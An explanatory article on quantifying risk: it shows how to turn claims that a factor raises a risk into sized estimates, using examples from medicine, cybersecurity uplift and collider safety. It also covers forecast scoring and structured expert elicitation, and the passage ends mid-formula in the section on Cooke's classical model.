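# Turning directional risk arguments into estimates of size without false precision

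## What separates "this raises the risk" from "by how much"

Risk assessment means working out which harms could happen, how likely they are and how bad they would be. "Risk" has several technical meanings. In safety engineering, it combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI.

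Many arguments about risk show that something, such as a new drug or a cheaper hacking tool, increases the probability or severity of harm, but not by how much. They support only a *directional claim*, which is that a factor raises or lowers a risk by an unstated amount. A *magnitude estimate* gives the amount as a single number, a range, or a distribution (how likely each possible value is). Anyone choosing between precautions needs the magnitude, because money spent on one risk is not available for another.

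Evidence can strongly support the claim that something raises a risk without showing by how much. The World Health Organization (WHO) places processed meat in Group 1 of its cancer classification, alongside tobacco smoking and asbestos, because there is convincing evidence that it causes cancer in humans. The groups rank the strength of the evidence, and WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) states that they do not measure how likely cancer is at a particular level of exposure. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic* gives a yearly toll of about 34,000 cancer deaths for processed meat and 1 million for tobacco, roughly a thirtyfold difference within one group.

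### What a directional claim leaves out

A bare directional claim leaves out the baseline, the size of the effect, the number of people or attempts exposed to it, anything that offsets it, and the period covered.

The *baseline* is the risk over a stated period if the factor were absent. Leaving it out did harm in Britain in 1995, when media reports and letters to doctors announced that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. According to *Words or numbers?*, a review of how written health information conveys risk, many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The question to ask was "double of what?" (Fischbach, 2026, *Maths in a minute*). The baseline was 1 woman in 7,000 a year, so the doubled risk was 2 in 7,000, an increase of about 0.014 percentage points.

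The same change in risk can sound large or small depending on whether it is described in relative or absolute terms. If p₀ is the baseline risk and p₁ is the risk with the factor present, the *relative change* is (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ and the *absolute change* is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points. A treatment that cuts a risk from 10% to 5% and one that cuts it from 2% to 1% (figures from *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*) both achieve a relative reduction of 50%, but the absolute reductions are five percentage points and one percentage point.

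Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how readers cope with a relative figure alone, using a live BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version said that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and the other said that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. When some readers of the 50% version were asked to estimate the two absolute risks, 97% got them wrong, with a median error of 11 percentage points on the higher risk and 6 on the lower. Readers who had seen the absolute figures and only had to recall them had a median error of zero. The comparison is uneven because one group was guessing and the other remembering, but readers do have to guess when a story omits the baseline. The median guesses were close to the truth, at 17 and 9 in 100. Farmer and colleagues attribute this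 to individual errors cancelling out and warn that it might not happen with a rare disease. They also think a relative figure may be the right one to give when a danger is rare but grave and the precaution is easy, as with seatbelts.

*Uplift* is the change from the baseline that the factor causes. The term has caught on in AI evaluation, where testers can easily measure what a model can do and then treat the score as the risk. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk calculation, not its output. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes asking how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm. This is hard to answer, at least in biology. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said AI's uplift is difficult to measure because data are uncertain, results vary between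 environments, and laboratory work requires tacit knowledge.

Exposure can matter as much as potency. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, divided up the deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. Men who only chewed betel quid, a stimulant, died of it at 3.81 times the rate of men with neither habit; for men who only smoked, the figure was 2.09. Yet the separate effect of chewing accounted for 18.5% of the deaths and that of smoking for 19.7%, because 52% of the men smoked and only 19% chewed. (A further 27.1% came from the two habits acting together.)

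The period a risk covers is easy to forget. A 1% chance each year, if it stays constant and the years are independent, becomes roughly a 40% chance over fifty years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Relative figures also depend on the period. Lee and Wu point out that smokers and non-smokers all eventually die, so comparing their chances of dying over a long enough period would show no deaths due to smoking.

### A tool that doubles an attack's chance of success

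The arithmetic needs three more terms. A *probability* is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another, such as the chance that an attack succeeds given that someone attempts it with a certain tool. *Expected harm* is an average weighted by probability: multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. For threats with a human attacker, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build it from four factors:

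expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose ten attackers each make five attempts a year, each success costs the victim £200,000, and a new tool doubles the chance of success.

| Case | Chance of success without the tool | Chance with it | Expected yearly harm without it | Expected yearly harm with it | Uplift |
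|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy attack | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | £1,000,000 | £2,000,000 | +£1,000,000 |
| Very hard attack | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | £1 | £2 | +£1 |
| Easy attack, defenders stop 30% of would-be successes | 1 in 10 | 1.4 in 10 | £1,000,000 | £1,400,000 | +£400,000 |
| Easy attack, defenders stop 60% of would-be successes | 1 in 10 | 0.8 in 10 | £1,000,000 | £800,000 | −£200,000 |

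The tool doubles the chance of success for both the easy attack and the very hard one, but the uplift differs by a factor of a million. An attack with a tiny baseline can still have as large an uplift if it does enough damage. If the very hard attack did £200 billion of damage, its uplift would also be £1 million a year.

The tool might affect more than the chance of success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish efficacy uplift (attempts succeed more often), volume uplift (attackers launch more of them) and target uplift (attackers can reach richer or better-defended victims). If the tool tripled the number of attackers and doubled their chance of success, the easy attack would cause £6 million of harm a year.

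The last two rows of the table add an *offsetting effect*. Software that finds security flaws helps the people who patch them as well as the people who exploit them. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* makes this point about advanced AI models. If the tool multiplies the attackers' chance of success by r, and defenders who use it stop a share d of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance of success changes by a factor of r(1 − d). The risk rises only if d is smaller than 1 − 1/r. With r = 2, that threshold is 50%, so someone who knows only that d lies between 30% and 60% cannot tell whether the tool raises or lowers the risk.

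Whether the tool increases or reduces expected harm can also depend on the period. If defenders stop only 20% of attempts that would otherwise succeed in the first year, but 60% in each later year, the tool adds £600,000 of expected harm in the first year and removes £200,000 in each year after that. It is therefore harmful over one year, breaks even over four, and is beneficial over ten.

Real cybersecurity was in much this position when the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review guided by more than 100 independent experts, came out. According to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*, the report found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, but left it uncertain whether this had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating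 Threats* identifies one obstacle that defenders face and attackers do not, the lack of standard ways to assure the quality of AI security tools. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects exposure to rise in the near term because attackers can deploy new tools with little infrastructure, but leaves open which side AI will favour in the end.

### Why nobody can simply count the arguments

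Counting the arguments that point the same way does not show how large an effect is. Medical researchers call this kind of tally vote counting. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) let reviewers who have nothing better count the studies that show benefit and those that show harm. If a treatment had no effect, the studies should split about evenly, so a lopsided count is some evidence that it does something. But the count "provides no information on the magnitude of effects", and it gives a small study the same weight as a large one.

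Counting arguments about mechanisms has the same problem. In the easy attack, with its baseline of 1 in 10, one argument may correctly identify something that adds 0.1 to the chance of success, and another something that adds 0.0001. A tally counts them equally, although the first effect is a thousand times larger. If there are five arguments for tiny effects on one side and one for a large effect on the other, the tally favors the wrong side by five to one.

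The arguments may also overlap. "The tool writes convincing emails", "the tool helps attackers who write poor English" and "the tool makes phishing cheaper" may largely describe one mechanism. Putting a number on each argument does not remove the overlap. Lee and Wu show this with a global study of deaths from oesophageal cancer, which attributed 39.1% of the deaths to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, and smaller shares to chewing tobacco, high body mass and a diet low in fruit. The five shares add up to 115.8%. Each can still be correct, because a death that required both smoking and drinking would have been prevented by removing either, and so counts under both. When Lee and Wu split the total so that it came to 100%, the five factors acting singly accounted for 41.9%, combinations of them for about 33%, and all other causes for 25.4%. Their split assumes, among other things, that the five factors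 occur independently in the population, and they admit that such assumptions are difficult to check. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* gives the general rule that the shares of a disease due to different factors cannot normally be summed.

### Checking an estimate afterwards

The more closely an author defines the outcome, the easier a magnitude estimate is to check. Murray and colleagues complain in their methodology paper that predictions built on words like "significantly" are much harder to falsify than a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage, which is clearly in doubt if the yearly figures do not move. "Cyberattacks will get much worse" is too vague to be proved false, but "Ransom payments reported to the national police will exceed £500 million in 2028" can be judged by a known date because it specifies the event, the threshold, the period and the source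 that settles it. Numbers also help before the outcome is known. Murray and colleagues published their cybersecurity estimates, despite the uncertainty, partly so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

Uplift is harder to check than total harm because the baseline is a world without the tool, which nobody can observe after the tool's release. If losses double, they might have doubled without it. An experiment that gives the tool to some people and withholds it from others can measure part of the effect, usually on a small scale.

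Even with a well-defined outcome, one result seldom shows whether a probability was right, since a forecaster who gave an event a 20% chance has not blundered if it happens. *Calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, is therefore a property of many forecasts together: events given 20% should happen about 20% of the time. The usual overall measure of accuracy goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on weather forecasting. In its common modern form the *Brier score* is

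B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is a stated probability, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives three firms chances of 80%, 30% and 10% of suffering a breach this year, and only the first suffers one. The score is (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 3, or about 0.05. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

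Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

Good calibration is not enough for a good Brier score. In Brier's example it rained on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which varied by occasion, scored better, at 0.19. (Brier's original scale runs from 0 to 2, so both figures are twice what the modern formula gives.) In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa breaks the score into a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones, plus a term for how unpredictable the events were. For a set of 64 forecasts he gets 0.012 − 0.061 +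 0.249, or about 0.20.

The score is nearly useless for very rare events. Forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million both score almost exactly zero each time nothing happens, so telling which is better would take thousands of comparable cases. Many of the risks people most want to measure are this rare, so we have to judge estimates of them largely by the method that produced them.

Four methods are in common use. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to collect, check and combine experts' numerical judgments. Reference-class forecasting takes its starting probability from how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases. In Fermi decomposition, the estimator splits an unknown quantity into factors, estimates each separately and combines the results. Scenario modelling sets out the paths to a harm, with a probability or a quantity at each step. Any of these methods can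 produce a falsely precise figure, one more exact than the evidence supports.

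## False precision and the ways to state an uncertain number

*False precision* can come from ordinary arithmetic. Suppose an analyst asks three colleagues what a data breach would cost their firm. They guess £1 million, £2 million and £4 million, and the analyst reports the average, £2,333,333. None of the colleagues knows the cost to within a million pounds, so most of those digits come only from dividing by three.

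False precision is different from *inaccuracy*, which is distance from the truth. If a breach later costs £2.3 million, the analyst's figure was accurate but still falsely precise. A colleague's estimate of "probably £1 million to £4 million" would be inaccurate if the breach cost £9 million, but not falsely precise.

*Overconfidence* is a fault in what someone believes. A forecaster is overconfident if the true value falls within only half of her 90% intervals (ranges that she thinks have a 90% chance of containing it). The analyst with the seven digits may privately expect to be wrong by a million pounds, in which case he is not overconfident. A pundit who is sure of an election result can be overconfident without giving any number.

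*Vagueness*, the opposite fault, means stating an estimate less exactly than the evidence allows. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written advice to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". The general who wrote it expected readers to understand "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

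### Randomness, ignorance and a wrong model

How precisely an estimate can be stated depends partly on where its uncertainty comes from. *Aleatory uncertainty* comes from randomness, as with the next roll of a fair die. More study of the die will not reduce it, but it tends to even out over many rolls, which is why an insurer can predict total claims better than any one customer's. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing a fixed quantity, as with a die that has already landed under a cup. Lifting the cup removes this uncertainty, but repetition does not even it out. If a firm misjudges how often attacks succeed, the same mistake affects its forecast for every attack.

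The model may also be wrong. For example, everyone may have assumed that the die under the cup has six sides when it has eight. This uncertainty is the hardest to quantify, because an analyst can try different values for a quantity in the model but not for one that nobody thought to include.

Real problems involve all of these. According to the National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), most environmental decisions include natural variability as well as doubt about models and their inputs, so making them requires both statistics and expert judgment. Touzet and colleagues think ignorance predominates in advanced AI. There is little historical data, and developers fit the systems to data instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint for predicting how the systems will behave.

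### The limit that a possible mistake puts on tiny probabilities

Doubt about the model matters most when the model yields a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the calculation is right. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Either the catastrophe occurs and the argument is sound, or it occurs and the argument is unsound. These cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

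P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a model puts the risk at 1 in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and the risk if it is wrong is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/10,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the model's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so refining the model until it gives 1 in a trillion would lower the total by only about 1%. If the model's figure were 10%, the correction would be too small to notice.

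Studies of published papers give a rough idea of how often careful arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Another study found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Neither figure applies directly to a risk assessment, because many of the 11% were rounding or copying slips that may not have changed any conclusions, and physicists may err less often than biomedical researchers. But showing that an argument has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong would take very strong evidence.

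Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into three parts, which are an adequate theory (T), an adequate model built from it (M), and correct calculations (C). If calculation errors are independent of the other two, the probability that the argument is sound is P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C). Each part has failed in the past. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know of radioactive decay, which heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

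Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. An influential analysis for the collider at Brookhaven, in New York, bounded the risk from one exotic form of matter at 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the bound. The safety case did contain a gap. It relied on the Earth and stars having survived natural collisions, but observers can exist only where their planet has survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. The flaw turned out to be harmless, because their corrected bound was even lower, at 1 in a trillion per year.

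Physicists published no probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a co-author of the collider's safety analysis spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were also one in a million, the total risk would be 10⁻¹², which is 28 orders of magnitude larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. The same problem applies to any extremely small figure, such as a published estimate of one laboratory accident in 33 billion years.

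A mistake is as likely to make a middling probability too high as too low, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Although any safety argument might be wrong, Ord and colleagues point out that independent arguments can still help show that an activity is safe. If two arguments share no assumptions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. The safety analysis for the Geneva collider layered its arguments in this way. The first was that any black holes would evaporate rapidly. If that was wrong, cosmic rays should already have made similar black holes in nature. Collider-made black holes could be dangerous when natural ones were harmless only if black holes shed their electric charge quickly, and known physics suggests that black holes unable to evaporate could not do that either. Finally,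 if black holes were stable and neutral after all, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest term to estimate. A flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking a catastrophe unlikely, but it doesn't make the catastrophe likely. If the risk after a failure is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10,000, the total in the worked example stays at about 1 in a billion. Ord and colleagues use the formula mainly to show what a defender of a tiny figure has to justify. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Geneva collider, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% to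 stay within that limit. They thought this too bold to assume without a further argument.

### Paté-Cornell's levels of analysis

An analyst has to decide how thoroughly to treat this uncertainty. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of treatment, numbered 0 to 5. The table applies them to the easy attack from the earlier example, in which 50 attempts a year each have a 1 in 10 chance of success and each success costs £200,000.

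| Level | What the analyst works out | Result for the easy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether a hazard exists | Attackers could break in |
| 1 | The worst case | All 50 attempts succeed: £10 million |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 1 in 5 succeed: £2 million |
| 3 | A best estimate | 1 in 10 succeed: £1 million |
| 4 | One probability distribution | A 19% chance of losing £2 million or more |
| 5 | A separate distribution for each assumption | The chance of losing £2 million or more is about 1 in 6,300, 2.5% or 56%, depending on the success rate |

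Levels 4 and 5 are based on the assumptions that the true success rate is equally likely to be 1 in 20, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. Level 4 averages the three cases, while Level 5 keeps them separate to distinguish randomness (how many attempts happen to succeed) from ignorance (which rate is true).

Level 0 analysis is enough if the firm can remove the hazard for almost nothing. Level 1 is enough if the firm could survive the worst case, although someone can usually imagine a worse one, such as 500 attempts. Upper bounds are unreliable for comparing risks, because one analyst may have been far more cautious than another. The best estimate at level 3 does not show that a £2 million loss is a serious possibility. Level 5 shows what research would be worth paying for. In this case, finding out the success rate would nearly settle whether such a loss is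 likely. But level 5's three distributions all come from the same model, so all three would be wrong if attacks did not succeed independently.

### Seven forms of estimate

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Point | "A 6% chance of a breach this year" | Gives no sign of how good the evidence is |
| Interval | "90% sure that losses will be £0.2 million to £3 million" | Omits which values inside are likelier, and how bad the rest could be |
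| Full distribution | A probability for every possible loss | Requires a shape that the evidence may not support |
| Order of magnitude | "Millions, not hundreds of thousands" | Too coarse for choosing between similar options |
| Bound | "Less than a 1% chance" | The true value may be far lower |
| Verbal scale | "Unlikely" | Readers attach different numbers to the word |
| Set of probabilities | "Anywhere from 2% to 10%, no value favored" | May fail to settle a decision |

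The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has to choose among such forms whenever it advises on a risk in food. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) recommends expressing as much of the overall uncertainty as possible in numbers, preferably probabilities. Words are ambiguous, and they tend to imply a judgment about whether a risk is acceptable, which is for the decision-maker to settle. Assessors must also list, beside the result, whatever they could not quantify, so that readers can tell what the result covers and that it holds only under the assumptions made about those things.

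A *verbal scale* can reduce the ambiguity by tying each phrase to a range. Under the US intelligence guidelines that Friedman and colleagues describe, "even chance" means 45% to 55%. Analysts do not always use the scale. A 2017 intelligence report on Russian interference in the US presidential election included one but expressed its key judgments with "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead. Confidence should describe the quality of the evidence, not the chance of the event. Most people, for example, would have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) want to remove ambiguity before any discussion of uncertainty starts, because a phrase like "few leakages" does not refer to a definite quantity until someone defines it.

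*Imprecise probability* uses a set of probabilities in place of one. Aven and Zio (2011) list it as one of five families of methods for representing uncertainty. Another is the theory of the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, from which Belief and Plausibility come.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much an expert does not know. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and the three unseen sides could be anything.

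*Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side certainly has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Two sides certainly have no star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

Lohn writes an expert's state of knowledge as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, adding up to 1. Then

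Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N, probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. An expert who gives a 0.25 probability of an AI catastrophe could have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], which means the expert knows everything relevant and has strong evidence against a catastrophe, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which means the expert knows almost nothing. Both triplets give a probability of 0.25, but the Plausibility is 0.25 for the first and 0.997 for the second. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

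The questions seem useful, but the arithmetic is less reliable. Dividing C by C + N assumes that the unseen sides of the die resemble the seen ones. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would instead give 5/12 for the die and about 0.5 for the second triplet, so the two results would no longer match. Plausibility can also be high with little supporting evidence. In the second triplet, it is 0.999 for *no* catastrophe, slightly higher than for a catastrophe.

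The choice of convention matters more when experts' estimates are combined. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's triplet is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, both values are 0.042 under one standard rule, while under another the Belief is 0.03 and the Plausibility is 0.32. Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. He defends the measures more as a way to communicate risk than as a way to measure it accurately.

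### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a one-off event as well as a repeated one. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that philosophers and economists, including Mill and Keynes, have long disputed this, but that policy decisions depend on beliefs about one-off events anyway.

Suppose a firm can pay £50,000 to prevent a breach that would cost £1 million. If it cares only about expected cost, the payment is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above 5%. If an analyst will say only that the chance is between 2% and 10%, the firm still can't tell whether to pay, because the payment is worthwhile at 10% but not at 2%. But it must either pay or not, and if it doesn't, it is acting as though the chance were below 5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point, that we can't avoid relying on rough and contested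 probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

If every value from 2% to 10% is equally likely, a Bayesian would average them to get a 6% chance of a breach and conclude that the firm should pay. Friedman and colleagues accept collapsing uncertainty about a *probability* into one number this way, but not uncertainty about a *quantity*, such as a loss, where the spread itself matters.

A defender of imprecise probabilities will answer that "equally likely" is an extra assumption, and that the analyst gave a range precisely because nothing supported it. The single number also loses information about how to learn. A coin that someone has tossed 10,000 times with even results and a coin nobody has tested may both get 50%, but five heads in a row should change our minds only about the untested one. So the firm needs one number to choose today, and the range to decide whether to investigate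 first. (Whether governments should act on such numbers when the catastrophe has no precedent is a further dispute.)

### How much accuracy vagueness costs

Officials often avoid numbers for fear of false precision. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman and colleagues tested whether anything is lost by being vague. They used 888,328 forecasts made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,832 participants gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would conduct a nuclear test before a certain date.

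The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into two, three or seven bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. The two-bin version represents phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The three-bin version represents low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven-bin version represents a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certain". They then compared Brier scores, where lower is better, before and after rounding. The table shows the average increase. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

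| Forecasters | 2 bins | 3 bins | 7 equal bins | 7 bins in the 2015 official scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

Vague language therefore wasted the most information from the best forecasters. The huge percentages can mislead, because superforecasters' scores were so low to begin with. A forecast of 97% for an event that happens scores 0.0009, and rounding it to 75% raises the score about seventy times, to 0.0625. Superforecasters' median loss with two bins was still 142%. For forecasters as a whole, a well-designed seven-step scale lost very little information.

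Nobody in the study forecast in words, so it measures the effect of rounding, not the effect of asking people to use a verbal scale. The participants were volunteers, and they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer periods within the tournament, but they had no data on forecasts made several years ahead.

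The results also suggest roughly how much precision is justified. On a deliberately conservative test, the average superforecaster could use about 11 bins, each roughly nine percentage points wide. This is evidence that they can distinguish 60% from 70%, but not that anyone can distinguish 61% from 62%. When ordinary forecasters gave a probability below about 14% or above about 86%, rounding it to the middle of its bin slightly improved the median score.

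## Structured expert elicitation

When there is too little data to calculate a risk, analysts usually ask experts for a number. Many structured procedures for doing this come from the nuclear industry. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) dates the first attempt at a standard to 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented its use of experts in a reactor safety study and found large differences between them.

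An analyst who simply asks three colleagues what a data breach would cost does not know whether they were pricing the same thing, how sure they are, or whether one was echoing another. In a structured procedure, the analyst words the question so that it has one definite answer, has each expert answer alone before hearing the others, asks for a range as well as a best guess, records the reasons, and combines the answers by a rule chosen in advance. Some procedures also test the experts on questions with known answers. (Polls of experts, such as the one on nuclear and other attacks that US Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, skip most of this.)

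Elicitation cannot supply knowledge that the experts lack. Colson and Cooke consider it best suited to quantities that scientists could measure in principle but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. It is unnecessary for the speed of light, which is already known, and inappropriate for the behavior of a god, on which there is no relevant science. They also warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behavior. This applies to many questions about war and crime.

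### Delphi studies

In a *Delphi study*, a facilitator sends experts the same briefing, and each expert separately returns an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates largely stop changing. The RAND Corporation, a US think tank, developed the method in the 1950s.

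Suppose the three colleagues start at £1 million, £2 million and £4 million. The summary shows that the highest estimate includes a regulator's fine. The other two had forgotten the fine, and they raise their estimates to £3 million and £3.5 million. Averaging the original guesses would have lost that information. If the person who remembered the fine was the most junior of the three, she might have kept quiet in a meeting. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, a 2015 review, counts reduced social pressure as a major strength of the technique compared with other group methods.

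However, agreement among experts does not show that their estimates are accurate. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's may move toward it because of a good argument or because he dislikes standing out, and the final spread looks the same either way. The procedure does not test how well the panel estimates. It is also slow and can be expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put a three-round study at three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour.

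### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi study in which the experts talk to one another. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps. Each expert investigates the question and answers it privately. The group then sees all the answers and discusses why they differ, often finding that people read the question differently or that one person had evidence the others lacked. The experts don't have to reach agreement. Each makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator aggregates these mathematically.

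For a quantity, the protocol's four-step question asks for:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

The extremes come before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator has to convert the ranges to a common level before combining them. If an expert gives a lowest value L, a highest value H, a best guess B and a confidence C, the range at a common level S is

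B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (H − B) × S/C

If an expert is 60% confident that a breach would cost £1 million to £4 million, with a best guess of £2 million, stretching that range linearly around her best guess gives a 90% interval of £0.5 million to £5 million. This method is crude, because if her lowest value had been £0.5 million, the interval would have started at minus £0.25 million.

The protocol works remotely and on a modest budget. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants in eight groups used it to make estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Murray and colleagues use it to supply estimates for their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

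### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed testing experts and weighting them by the results. His *classical model* adds *calibration questions*, also called seed questions, to the questions of interest. The calibration questions come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of a panel that meets in November to estimate vaccination rates that the World Health Organization will publish in December.

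For every question, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first figure, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The three figures create four bins, into which the true values should fall 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Here are two experts' results on ten questions:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistical accuracy |
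|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Anna | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |

The *statistical accuracy* score measures how well the results fit the stated percentiles. If n is the number of questions, sᵢ the share of true values in bin i and pᵢ the expected share, the analyst calculates

R = 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

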